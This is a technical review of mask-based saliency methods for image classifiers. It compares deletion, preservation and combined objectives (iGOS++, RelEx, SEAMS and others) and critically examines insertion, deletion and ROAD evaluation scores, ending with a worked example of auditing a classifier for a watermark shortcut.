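With an area weight of 0.1 per part, the loss falls steadily as either $m_1$ or $m_2$ rises. Descent therefore selects both copies from any starting mask, whereas deletion alone can get stuck and preservation alone chooses arbitrarily between the copies.

If the classifier requires both parts, so that $f=m_1m_2$, the difference is again $m_1+m_2-1$. For any given mask, the hybrid has the same value in both cases, so optimizing it cannot show whether $a$ and $b$ are alternatives or are both needed.

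The same happens with larger groups of parts. For any classifier with scores $v(S)$ between 0 and 1, define a second one by $v'(S)=1-v(N\setminus S)$. Then

$$v'(S)-v'(N\setminus S)=v(S)-v(N\setminus S)$$

for every region. When the scores are 0 or 1, the second classifier's sufficient regions are the first one's destroying regions, and the reverse. "Any 3 of 10" and "any 8 of 10" are such a pair. Their separate masks swap sizes, while the combined mask has eight parts in both. Dabkowski and Gal's loss treats the two goals less symmetrically, but the smallest region that meets both is still the same.

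Their reason for combining the goals is therefore convincing if "informative" means marking more of the evidence in a single picture. This is useful for outlining objects, and they name segmentation as future work. Bharti and colleagues point out that they didn't examine how the combined region might differ from the SSR and SDR. A reader who wants to know how the classifier uses the evidence can learn more from the two separate masks.

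The problem appears in Dabkowski and Gal's masks for "ski" and "bearskin", which include some of the surroundings as well as the object. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that the classifier needs the surroundings as supporting evidence to recognize the class. But the loss would also favor including the surroundings if they could keep the class score high without the object. Scoring the skis and their surroundings separately would distinguish these explanations.

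## What have later combined objectives changed, and did the maps improve?

A later method, *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020), does use a separate mask for each goal, although it joins them into one map at the end. It aims to correct a weakness in I-GOS, the same group's deletion-only method. According to Li, I-GOS tended to break the features a classifier uses without covering them, as it may have done with the daddy longlegs, so the selected region alone didn't produce a confident prediction. The problem was worse with finer masks.

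### Two masks joined into one

Let $d$ be the deletion mask and $p$ the preservation mask, each with a value of 1 where it selects a pixel. The joined mask $s$ satisfies

$$1-s(u) = (1-d(u))(1-p(u)),$$

so if the masks contain only zeros and ones, $s$ selects every pixel that either mask selects. The loss is

$$f_c(\Phi(x_0;1-d)) - f_c(\Phi(x_0;p)) + f_c(\Phi(x_0;1-s)) - f_c(\Phi(x_0;s)) + g(s).$$

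The first two terms apply one goal to each mask. The next two apply both goals to the joined mask, and $g(s)$ contains the area and smoothness penalties. (In the paper, 0 marks the selected region, so joining the masks is a plain multiplication.)

Joining the masks this way makes sense because, with a monotone score, the union of a sufficient region and a destroying region meets both goals. But the area penalty applies only to $s$, so $p$ can include any pixel already in $d$ without increasing the penalty. For the two seals, $d$ has to cover both animals, so $p$ can also cover both instead of shrinking to part of one face. The two intermediate masks therefore can't be treated as an SDR and an SSR, even though the method optimizes them separately.

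A simpler loss would use one mask and add the deletion and preservation objectives. Khorram and colleagues write that this sum does worse than either objective alone, but their ablation results support the claim only for 28 by 28 masks. The case for using two masks is therefore weaker than they suggest.

### How iGOS++ updates the masks

Like I-GOS, iGOS++ averages the gradient of the score over a series of images. For the deletion terms, the series again leads to the fully replaced image. For the preservation terms, it leads to the intact image, which should have a high score.

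This helps in the earlier example, where preservation gets stuck because the classifier needs both parts and the search starts from a fully replaced image. Averaging over images between the replaced image and the intact one gives each part a slope of about $1/6$. This exceeds the example's area weight of 0.1, so the mask starts to reveal both parts.

iGOS++ handles the penalties and step sizes as I-GOS does, and it also adds fresh noise to the image at each point in the series. According to Li, ablations showed that the noise helped significantly, especially with 224 by 224 masks.

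The averaging needs one image with a high score and another with a low one. XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a page from an explanation toolkit, warns that the method works poorly when the classifier has very low confidence or predicts wrongly. Low confidence is probably a problem because the intact image then scores little higher than the replaced one, so the path between them gives little guidance.

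The smoothness term is also new:

$$\sum_u e^{-\nabla x_0(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\|\nabla s(u)\|_\beta^\beta.$$

It multiplies the usual penalty by a factor that depends on the colour difference between neighbouring pixels. The factor is 1 where the colours are the same, 0.37 where they differ by $\sigma$, and 0.02 where they differ by $2\sigma$. A mask edge therefore adds little to the loss along a sharp outline but much more inside a uniform area.

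Li reports that a penalty favoring masks that follow edges in the picture helps most at high resolution, where it prevents scattered masks. The penalty also makes neat outlines less informative about the classifier, because it favors them regardless of what the classifier uses.

### Higher insertion scores, mixed deletion scores

Li gives the insertion scores for both methods, and Khorram and colleagues report deletion scores for ResNet50:

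| Mask resolution | Insertion score, I-GOS | Insertion score, iGOS++ | Change in deletion score on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 66% | 73% | worse, from 0.1607 to 0.1810 |
| 28 by 28 | 59% | 72% | better |
| 224 by 224 | 59% | 72% | better |

Better maps have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores. With a 7 by 7 mask, the insertion gain was smaller than with finer masks, and the deletion score got worse. This pattern fits the weakness that Li describes. A fine mask can cut through a feature, so adding a preservation goal has more to correct. A 7 by 7 mask can only remove large patches, which leaves less room for such cuts.

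iGOS++ adds a new smoothness term as well as a second objective, so its gains at high resolution can't all be credited to combining deletion with preservation.

The insertion score is also close to what the new terms optimize. Li describes the change as optimizing the insertion metric in addition to deletion. Higher insertion scores show that the optimization worked, but they are weaker evidence that the maps became better explanations.

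### Printed characters on X-rays

The best evidence that the maps are useful comes from a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. When Khorram and colleagues applied iGOS++ to it, some of the maps highlighted characters printed on the image. Li shows that the classifier still predicted COVID-19 from one image that contained only a character from the corner and a blurred chest.

The classifier learned this shortcut even though the training set had more than 10,000 images. After the researchers removed the characters from the data, the classifier's recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) improved. The abstract says that precision improved too, but it stayed flat in the results table.

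The researchers found a specific error, confirmed it with an edited image and improved the classifier by correcting it, so this result doesn't depend on a deletion or insertion score. They may not have needed a combined objective to find the error, though. Li compares the map with a Grad-CAM map that was too coarse to show anything more specific than the chest area, but a fine deletion-only mask might have marked the same characters.

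### A term for the second dog

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) also combines the two objectives, adding deletion to a preservation loss. It motivates the addition with an image of two dogs that a classifier labels "dog", which raises the same problem as the two seals.

Their method, RelEx, optimizes one mask over 100 noisy copies of the image. The added term is the average of

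$$-\log\big(1-f_c(\Phi(x_i;1-m))\big)$$

over the noisy copies $x_i$, with zero as the replacement. It is large when the classifier still recognizes a dog in the remainder.

With the published weights, the new term should be strong enough to make the mask include the second dog. Suppose the mask has one value for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image, and the second dog fills 20% of the image. Selecting that dog adds about 1.0 to the area penalty. If this lowers the remainder's probability for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.01, the new term falls by 2.3, so the total loss is lower with both dogs selected.

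The logarithm also changes how the optimization starts. The table gives the slope of three remainder penalties with respect to the class's logit:

| Class probability of the remainder | Probability itself | Dabkowski and Gal's term | RelEx's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

When a second dog keeps the remainder's probability near 1, the first two penalties have almost no slope. RelEx's term is steepest there, so removing even a little of the dog's evidence lowers the penalty. When the probability is near zero, Dabkowski and Gal's term is the steepest, so optimization with it continues to remove traces that RelEx would leave.

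Lim and colleagues tested RelEx without the batch of noisy copies and with different numbers of optimization steps, but not without the deletion term, so it is unknown whether that term improved the masks. Their main results concern adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the classifier. RelEx recovered the original class of these images far more reliably than the other methods did, but that result is for the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of the deletion term.

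On ordinary ImageNet images, they report a deletion score and a preservation score, which measures how long the class probability survives as pixels are removed from least to most important:

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Preservation score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RelEx | 0.057 | 0.409 |
| FGVis | 0.064 | not given |
| SmoothGrad | 0.080 | 0.385 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.565 |

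Lim and colleagues claim that RelEx has the best deletion and preservation scores, but Grad-CAM's preservation score is clearly higher. They also define an overall measure, the harmonic mean of the preservation score and 1 minus the deletion score. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is 0.57 for RelEx and 0.69 for Grad-CAM. RelEx therefore came second overall, even though both scores correspond closely to terms in its loss, which should have favored it.

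Another experiment raises the possibility of artifacts. Lim and colleagues took 400 images from a single class of CIFAR-10 and optimized masks for all ten of the data set's classes. The masked images scored close to 1 for whichever class the mask was supposed to explain. They conclude that RelEx can extract evidence for any class as long as the image contains it. The limousine that FGVis's developers produced from a lizard suggests that the optimizer may instead have created the evidence. RelEx has no smoothness penalty to discourage this, and the deletion term doesn't help when the remainder already has a low score for the false class.

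### Low class score or maximum entropy

RelEx, like the earlier combined losses, requires only that the remainder have a low score for one class. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested a different requirement, which is that the classifier should have no preference among the classes at all. Their loss maximizes the correct class's probability on the kept region and the entropy of the prediction on the remainder:

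$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

When entropy is at its maximum of 6.91 for 1,000 classes, the correct class has a very low score, but a low score doesn't imply high entropy. If the correct class has a probability of 0.0001, another class has 0.9, and the rest share the remainder equally, the entropy is only about 1.0.

In the photograph of a colobus monkey, removing the selected region changed the label to "guenon". That change can satisfy a loss that only lowers the "colobus" score. Maximizing entropy would also favor removing the evidence for "guenon", and therefore more of the animal. Creating an artifact that resembles another class would also be much less useful, because a confident wrong prediction has low entropy.

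The disadvantage of maximizing entropy is that the mask becomes less specific to one class and closer to a map of everything the classifier recognizes. If a photograph shows a seal and a boat, the classifier may confidently predict "boat" once the seal is removed. Maximizing entropy then favors selecting the boat as well, even if the boat has no effect on the seal score.

### Which combination won?

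Like Dabkowski and Gal, Phang and colleagues trained a network to predict the masks, but they didn't give it the class. They compared the objectives by localization error on a held-out part of ImageNet's training set, using a ResNet-50 classifier. They left the classifier fixed in one setting. In the other, they continued training it on masked images and optimized the masks against a pool of its past versions, a method they took from Żołna and colleagues.

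| Objective | Fixed classifier | Continually trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single objective | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| High class score when kept, low class score on the remainder | 38.0% | 33.8% |
| High class score when kept, maximum entropy on the remainder | 35.7% | 33.4% |

The combination with entropy did best in both settings, but it beat the other combination by only 0.4 points when the classifiers continued to train. Each objective had its own area weight, so combining objectives also added a setting to tune. Phang and colleagues found that tuning the two weights separately helped a lot, which may account for part of the advantage over a single objective.

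With the fixed classifier, the average mask value was 11.6% when the objective required only a low class score for the remainder, and 35.5% when it required high entropy. This fits the idea that a small edit can lower one class's score by making another class more likely. But the smaller masks may also be accurate for a classifier that relies on a small part of each object. Localization error can't distinguish these two explanations because it compares the mask with a box around the whole object.

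The combined objectives also didn't win on every measure. On a pixel-level measure of how well masks match objects, the highest score in the whole comparison, 64.2, went to a single objective with a fixed classifier. The next highest was 61.2. (The table's labels for the single objectives conflict with the text, so it isn't clear which one this was.)

Filling the removed regions didn't reduce the localization error either. For the fixed classifier, the error was 36.1% without filling, 36.2% with blur, and over 39% with either of two generative models. Phang and colleagues suggest that filling may matter less when the classifier has learned to handle masked images, but that doesn't explain the result for the fixed classifier.

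The loss doesn't use the boxes, so localization is a more independent test than the insertion score was for iGOS++. It isn't fully independent, because Phang and colleagues used localization error to choose among designs. They then retrained the chosen design and tested it on the official validation images. The error was 35.8% with continually trained classifiers, just below the 36.1% that Żołna and colleagues reported. With a fixed classifier it was 39.7%, worse than the 36.7% that Dabkowski and Gal reported for their ResNet-50 masks in 2017. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network had the advantage of receiving the class as an input.

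Phang and colleagues point out that masks trained against a changing pool of classifiers may be inadequate for interpreting one particular classifier. Their lowest errors therefore show better object localization, but the combined loss hasn't clearly produced better explanations of a given model.

### Ten examples per class

Phang and colleagues also found that the masking network can be trained with little data. With ten training images for each of the 1,000 classes, the median localization error over five runs was 38.5%. This was 0.7 points worse than using the whole training set for the same limited number of steps, and 2.7 points worse than the fully trained network. Ten images from every class also worked better than 125 images from each of 100 classes.

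These results are for the continually trained classifiers. The masking network is small and takes the classifier's internal activity as input, mostly from its last layers, so much of the information about the object's location was probably available before training began. The method therefore needs little compute, but a low localization error is weak evidence that the network has learned to find the smallest region for each image.

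### The same combination for molecules

Some explanations of graph classifiers can be checked against known answers. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) combine a factual goal, which keeps the prediction using only the selected edges, with a counterfactual goal, which changes the prediction when those edges are removed. In one data set, a nitrobenzene group determines whether a molecule counts as mutagenic. A factual method found 85% of the group's edges with a precision of 60%, a counterfactual method found 39% with a precision of 66%, and the combination found 89% with a precision of 65%. On the two data sets where Tan and colleagues varied the weight between the goals, every mixture beat either goal alone. The loss doesn't use the known group, so these gains aren't built into it. They also report that the selected edges preserve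 the prediction more often, and that removing them changes it more often, but the loss optimizes both of those conditions. The results for each goal alone also depend on the task. Here, removing a few edges breaks the whole group, as with a classifier that needs two parts together. If two separate groups were each enough for the prediction, the counterfactual explanation should be larger than the factual one.

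### A return to preservation

Some later work uses only one of the two objectives. The 2026 method of Trędowicz and colleagues optimizes a full-resolution mask for preservation alone and instead changes what fills the unselected area. The fill comes from two automatically generated sources, one of them blurred to retain the overall structure of the scene and reduce artifacts.

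## Can deletion and insertion scores show which objective is better?

Much of the evidence for iGOS++ and RelEx consists of deletion and insertion scores. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed both scores because agreement with boxes drawn by people can't show what caused a prediction. If a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road under it, a map that marks the road is correct, but a comparison with a box around the car counts the road as an error.

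### From a map to a score

Both scores start from a finished saliency map, which ranks the pixels from most to least important. *Supplementary material for "RISE"* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the steps for the deletion score:

1. Record the class probability for the original image.
2. Set the highest-ranked remaining pixels to a constant colour, a fixed number at a time.
3. Record the probability after each step, until no original pixels remain.
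4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion score starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here are two made-up curves with five steps each:

| Pixels removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
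| Probability during insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the area is 0.2 times the sum of the probabilities, with the first and last counted at half weight. That gives a deletion score of 0.25 (lower is better) and an insertion score of 0.74 (higher is better).

The two scores replace hidden pixels differently. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring a small region barely affects a good classifier, which can fill in the details from the surroundings, so they use a constant colour for deletion. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because an oval patch on a plain background could look like a balloon. Blur also gave every method a higher insertion score than a plain background did.

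Published scores may also cover different parts of the curve. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies rank all the pixels, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

### Each score matches one objective

After $k$ steps, the insertion curve shows the score with only the highest-ranked pixels present, which the preservation objective maximizes. The deletion curve shows the score with those pixels removed, which the deletion objective minimizes.

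This gives a mask an advantage on the matching score. Suppose a preservation mask covers a fraction $a$ of the image and sustains a score $p$. If the score is monotone and the replacement is the same, the insertion curve stays at $p$ or above once the whole region is visible, so

$$\text{insertion score} \ge p(1-a).$$

For a mask that covers 10% of the image and sustains 0.9, the insertion score is at least 0.81. Similarly, if removing a region of size $d$ lowers the score from $v(N)$ to $q$, then

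$$\text{deletion score} \le d\,v(N) + (1-d)\,q.$$

If removing 10% of the image lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, the deletion score is guaranteed to be at most 0.18. The guarantee is much weaker when the removed region is large, and neither mask has a similar guarantee on the other score.

With redundant evidence the difference can be extreme. Take an image with five equal parts, where $a$ and $b$ are the evidence and the other three are background. The score is 0 or 1:

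| The classifier needs | Order of the ranking | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| either $a$ or $b$ | $a$ first, $b$ last | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| either $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ first | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| both $a$ and $b$ | $a$ first, $b$ last | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$ first | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the map has the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. Marking the second copy lowers the deletion score to 0.3 without changing the insertion score. When the classifier needs both parts, only the insertion score shows that a map has missed one.

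Ranking $a$ and $b$ first is best on both scores here, but sometimes no ranking is best on both. Suppose the classifier needs either $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$, and these four parts make up the whole image. The order $a,b,c,d$ then scores 0.625 on both insertion and deletion, while $a,c,b,d$ scores 0.375 on both. The first order is better for insertion, where higher scores are better, and the second is better for deletion, where lower scores are better.

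### Which score do researchers prefer?

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends the deletion score because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the data. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives the same reason and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores.

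Both papers also had an interest in the choice. The method in *Making Sense of Dependence* does best on deletion. The method in *Look at the Variance!* scored well below RISE on insertion in all four comparisons, for example 0.370 against 0.546. (RISE is the saliency method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the scores. It averages random masks, weighted by the class probability each one gives.)

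Resolution also affects the scores. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and a MobileNetV2 classifier, *Making Sense of Dependence* found that a finer grid improved the deletion score and a coarser one improved the insertion score. A sharp map can isolate the few most important pixels, while a spread-out map restores more of the secondary evidence. Two masks with the same objective can therefore score differently if their resolutions differ.

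### Masks that don't rank pixels

A mask with only zeros and ones selects a set of pixels but doesn't rank them for removal. If it selects 10% of a 224 by 224 image, about 5,000 pixels are tied for first place and about 45,000 for last. The order within each group depends on the sorting code or on tiny differences in the mask values.

In the example with two copies, a binary mask that selects only $a$ leaves $b$ tied with the background. If the tie-break puts $b$ second, the deletion score is 0.3. If $b$ comes third, fourth or last, the score is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The mask and its insertion score of 0.9 are the same in every case.

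For a small preservation mask that works, ties in the pixel ranking have little effect on the insertion score, because the bound above holds for any order. The deletion score is less reliable, since most of its curve is measured after the selected pixels have been removed. A fairer comparison would measure the model's score at the mask's size, once with only the selected region visible and once with only that region replaced.

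### Cropping instead of masking

Dabkowski and Gal's crop-based measure needs only a region. With the crop enlarged to the classifier's input size, it is

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the class probability for the crop. Lower is better. Halving the area improves the measure as much as doubling the probability, until the area reaches 5%.

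Dabkowski and Gal describe this measure as "almost a direct translation of the SSR", so it favors preservation over their own combined objective. Suppose a crop of one seal's face covers 5% of the photograph and scores 0.9, while a crop of both seals covers half of it and scores 0.95. The measure is about $-2.9$ for the face and $-0.6$ for both seals, so the face gets the better result, although only the larger crop contains all the evidence.

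Cropping prevents the mask's shape from creating artifacts, but it changes the object's size and proportions. For GoogLeNet, using a centred box that covers half the image improved the score from 1.366 for the whole image to 0.645. Almost all of that improvement comes from the smaller area, since $\log 0.5$ is $-0.69$. The rest comes from the classifier doing slightly better on the enlarged centre than on the full picture. The measure also favours compact regions, because two small patches in opposite corners require a crop as large as the whole image.

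### Removing pixels in both orders

Another remedy is to remove the pixels twice, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. Blücher and colleagues combined the two orders in a 2024 measure.

Removing the least important pixels first is the insertion test in reverse. After 90% of the pixels are removed, the image shows only the top 10%, as it does after inserting 10% on the same background. A *high* curve is good in this order. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement, the difference between the areas under the least-important-first and most-important-first removal curves is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

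The difference between the insertion and deletion scores is lower for a map that covers only one of two copies. In the table above, it is 0 when the second copy comes last and 0.6 when both copies come first. But it is also 0 and 0.6 for the classifier that needs both parts, so it can't distinguish the two classifiers. The fixed-area hybrid has the same limitation, because the difference is the hybrid's objective averaged over every area. A mask optimized for both goals should therefore score well on the difference.

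### Could the mask justify a wrong label?

A high insertion score may also come from the shape of the mask, because the boundary between kept and grey pixels can itself raise the classifier's score for a label. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by making a map for every label, including wrong ones.

Let $f$ be the classifier's probability for a label on the full image, and let $g$ be the insertion score of the map for that label, with grey as the replacement. Leaving out small floors that keep tiny probabilities from dominating, the two measures are

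$$\text{completeness} = \min(g/f,\,1), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min(f/g,\,1).$$

Completeness is low if the map can't support a label to which the classifier assigns a high probability. Soundness is low if the map supports a label much more than the full image does. Gupta and colleagues score each image by its worst label and average over images.

In one photograph, the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 0.67. A map from the paper's own method has an insertion score of 0.65 for that label and a completeness value of 0.97. Phang and colleagues' map has an insertion score of 0.43 and a completeness value of 0.64.

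A small photograph of a bird illustrates the soundness problem. The classifier gives "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. A mask optimized for "bird" has an insertion score of about 0.90, but one optimized for "frog" reaches 0.71, even with a smoothness penalty. For a picture of a ship, by contrast, the mask for "cat" reaches only 0.18. An ordinary insertion test would never reveal the high score for "frog", because it uses only the map for the predicted label.

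Gupta and colleagues also report that smoothness penalties and coarse masks improve soundness. Until then, the main reason to use them was that the resulting masks looked more natural. Their method optimizes for preservation and fills the rest of the image with pixels from another image chosen at random. It did about as well as earlier mask methods on the usual scores.

Soundness is a useful check on preservation masks, but it doesn't test deletion. It can also penalize a correct mask. When hiding a distraction raises the score above that of the whole image, as in the porcupine photograph, $g$ may exceed $f$ even though the mask shows real evidence.

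### SEAMS, a preservation-only method

The method of Trędowicz and colleagues, called SEAMS, offers a recent comparison between preservation alone and a combined objective. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x_0)\|^2 + 2\alpha,$$

where $g$ is now the output to preserve, such as a class probability, $\tilde{x}$ is the edited image and $\alpha$ is the area budget. The average is over random crops, rotations and colour changes of the edited image. Because the first term is a squared difference, a score above the original costs as much as one equally far below it. Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game would favor the higher score.

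SEAMS learns the budget together with the mask. It rescales the raw mask values so that their average is $\alpha$, then caps them at 1. Raising one pixel's share lowers the others', which pushes the mask towards zeros and ones without a separate penalty.

The edited image mixes three sources:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_0 + m''\,x_{\text{dist}} + (1-m-m'')\,x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad m'' = \min(1-m,\alpha).$$

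Here $x_{\text{dist}}$ is a distractor, a copy of the same photograph warped and recoloured until the classifier's response changes substantially. With a 10% budget, a fully replaced pixel is 10% distractor and 90% blur.

Most of the replacement is therefore a blurred version of the original, and some masks depend on that blur. Across ten images, the class probability averaged 0.934 with blur around the selected region and 0.682 with grey. For an image of a spaniel, it fell from 0.932 with blur to 0.341 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues reasonably argue that this isn't a defect of the optimization, but the spaniel's region is sufficient only when a blurred version of the dog surrounds it.

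### Which way do the deletion results point?

The main benchmark runs two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, on correctly classified ImageNet images. The paper doesn't give a sample size, but the width of its confidence intervals implies about 420 images.

SEAMS beat every competitor on the benchmark's "pixel-deletion" test, which measures preservation because it removes the *least* important pixels first and higher scores are better. It led iGOS++ by 8.8 points on ViT-B/16 and 6.3 on DeiT-III-B/16, and led Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations by 12.4 and 15.0 on the same models. The paper gives conventional deletion scores only for SEAMS, such as 0.257 on the smaller ViT-S/16.

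The conventional order does appear in another part of the benchmark, which uses ROAD, a test that Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROAD doesn't require retraining the classifier. It estimates each removed pixel from the surrounding ones and adds noise, so the edited image reveals less about the mask's shape than a constant colour would. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Test | Better | SEAMS | iGOS++ | Extremal perturbations |
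|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, constant colour | higher | 64.9 | 53.2 | 48.8 |
| ROAD, only the top 10% kept | higher | 74.2 | 42.8 | 23.7 |
| ROAD, only the top 20% kept | higher | 80.2 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ROAD, least important removed first | higher | 80.2 | 76.2 | 70.4 |
| ROAD, most important removed first | lower | 39.7 | 27.4 | 44.4 |

SEAMS wins the four preservation tests and loses the deletion test to iGOS++ by about 12 points. On DeiT-III-B/16 the pattern is the same, with 39.2 for SEAMS and 27.9 for iGOS++ in the last row. (The caption of the insertion table says that the mark beside each competitor means "significantly better" than SEAMS. The scores show the opposite, so the caption has the two marks reversed.)

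The difference between the two ROAD orders favors the combined method. Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives 48.8 for iGOS++, 40.5 for SEAMS and 26.0 for extremal perturbations. On DeiT-III-B/16, the differences are 53.9, 45.9 and 27.4. LeGrad, which doesn't optimize a mask, gets 48.1 and 51.9.

Redundant evidence could explain why SEAMS does worse on deletion. In photographs of several strawberries or a row of monitors, its masks usually concentrate on one or a few objects, so deleting the selected pixels leaves the other objects visible. This explanation remains a guess because the benchmark doesn't report separate results for images with one object and images with several.

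Even if a preservation-only mask beat a combined one in the conventional order, the deletion goal could still be useful. When an image has no redundant evidence, removing the region that sustains the score may also destroy it, and the mask from the better optimizer would then score better.

### What else differs between the methods

Extremal perturbations optimize for preservation by default, like SEAMS, yet they score worse than iGOS++ on all five tests in the table. The objective is therefore not the only thing that affects the scores. SEAMS has a mask value for every pixel, whereas extremal perturbations are smooth by design. SEAMS also combines three optimization runs per image, which takes 6,000 runs of the classifier and about 49 seconds.

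Smooth masks are at a serious disadvantage on ROAD. In a control experiment with 100 images and ViT-S/16, the average class probability was 51.6% when a random scatter of 10% of the pixels was kept, 58.8% with SEAMS masks, and only 13.5% with a central box of the same area. ROAD can rebuild much of an image from evenly scattered pixels, but not from a single patch. SEAMS's large lead over extremal perturbations at 10% may therefore be due more to how scattered its pixels are than to how well they explain the prediction.

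Tests that keep a fixed share of the pixels also have the problem with ties. SEAMS's score with 10% of pixels kept fell from 79.6 to 73.1 as the number of optimization steps rose from 50 to 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer optimization makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. After 2,000 steps, the average budget for a class probability on ViT-B/16 was 1.5%, so most of the top 10% would be pixels that the mask left out.

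Maps with negative values have an advantage over masks because they can mark pixels as evidence against the class. Removing those pixels first can raise the score above that of the full image. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method that produces such maps, scored 83.1 on ViT-B/16 when ROAD removed the least important pixels first, while SEAMS scored 80.2.

One experiment reduces the worry that SEAMS masks are artifacts of a single network. With 10% of the pixels kept, masks optimized for ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 60.3% on ViT-S/16, slightly more than the 58.8% for masks optimized on ViT-S/16 itself. Masks optimized on ViT-S/16 transferred less well, scoring 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny compared with 67.7% for its own masks. The SEAMS paper concludes that different networks rely on different evidence because the two networks' regions overlap so little, but the first result complicates this. If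 ViT-S/16 does just as well with the other network's pixels, the small overlap may only mean that each mask shows one of several sufficient regions.

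## What can a reader conclude about a model from each kind of mask?

If a preservation mask contains one of several sufficient regions, a reader can conclude that the region was enough for the classifier, but not that the classifier needed it. In the earlier notation, the mask shows that $v(S) \ge t$ for one image and one replacement. Whether the classifier needs $S$ depends on $v(N \setminus S)$, the score with only $S$ replaced, which the preservation objective does not measure.

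A deletion mask $D$ shows that $v(N \setminus D) < t$, so removing the whole region was enough to lose the class. It doesn't show that $D$ could sustain the class alone, which depends on $v(D)$, or that the classifier needs each part of $D$. To test one part, a researcher has to put it back and see whether the class returns.

If the score is monotone, each mask also supports a conclusion about the rest of the image:

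- With a preservation mask, no single part outside $S$ is indispensable, because removing it leaves all of $S$ visible.
- With a deletion mask, no region outside $D$ is sufficient, because even everything outside $D$ together isn't enough.

A preservation mask over a dog's face shows that the classifier can recognize the dog without the grass, though the grass may still affect its output when present.

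These conclusions hold only for the replacement that produced the mask, unless someone tests the mask with others. Fong and Vedaldi did this for deletion. They simplified their masks into binary shapes and used them to replace parts of 5,000 ImageNet images with blur, noise or a constant colour. GoogLeNet's average score fell quickly with all three.

### Why "minimally sufficient" is the wrong term

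Fong and Vedaldi call the face of a Pekinese dog, the upper half of a truck and the spoon in a "chocolate sauce" image "minimally sufficient parts", but they found these parts by deletion. Their result shows that removing the spoon was enough to *suppress* the class, not that the spoon alone was enough to produce it. In the earlier bicycle example, removing one wheel suppresses the class even though one wheel alone isn't enough to sustain it.

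"Minimally" is also too strong. They drew the tightest box around the region that each of several saliency methods marked, blurred it, and found that their own method gave the smallest boxes that suppressed the score by 80% to 99%. This comparison can't rule out a smaller region that none of the methods found.

### Auditing a classifier for a watermark

Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier recognizes horses by a watermark that a photo agency prints on its horse pictures. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which neural networks learned a shortcut of this kind, relying on source tags.

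The auditor takes one photograph that the classifier labels "horse", sets a threshold of 0.5, and scores two edited versions, one that keeps only the watermark and one that replaces only the watermark.

| Watermark alone sustains "horse" | Removing it destroys "horse" | Conclusion for this photograph | Error to look for elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The watermark is enough, and the horse alone isn't | Watermarked cars labeled "horse", and clean horses missed |
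| yes | no | The watermark is enough, but so is the rest of the picture | Watermarked cars labeled "horse" |
| no | yes | The classifier needs the watermark together with something else | Clean horses missed |
| no | no | The watermark is neither enough nor required here | Possibly none, but the watermark may still contribute |

The last row doesn't show that the classifier ignores the watermark. Suppose the classifier needs any two of the watermark, the horse's head and the horse's body to recognize a horse. In a photograph with all three, the watermark fails both tests, because it isn't enough alone and the head and body are enough without it. But in a photograph that shows only the horse's head, the classifier recognizes the horse only if the watermark is there.

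An optimized mask may miss the watermark, and the better objective for finding it is the opposite of the one that seems natural. If the watermark alone is enough, the hitting-set relation requires every destroying region to overlap it. A successful deletion mask must therefore mark at least part of the watermark, while a preservation mask may show only the horse's head. If removing the watermark destroys the score, every sufficient region must overlap it, so now the preservation mask has to mark it and the deletion mask may show only the head. (Both guarantees need a monotone score, one threshold and one replacement.)

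The auditor should also check two control scores. If the fully replaced image already scores above 0.5, a high score with only the watermark kept is weak evidence that the watermark produced it. If replacing an equally large patch of empty sky also sharply lowers the score, the edit itself may be causing the drop.

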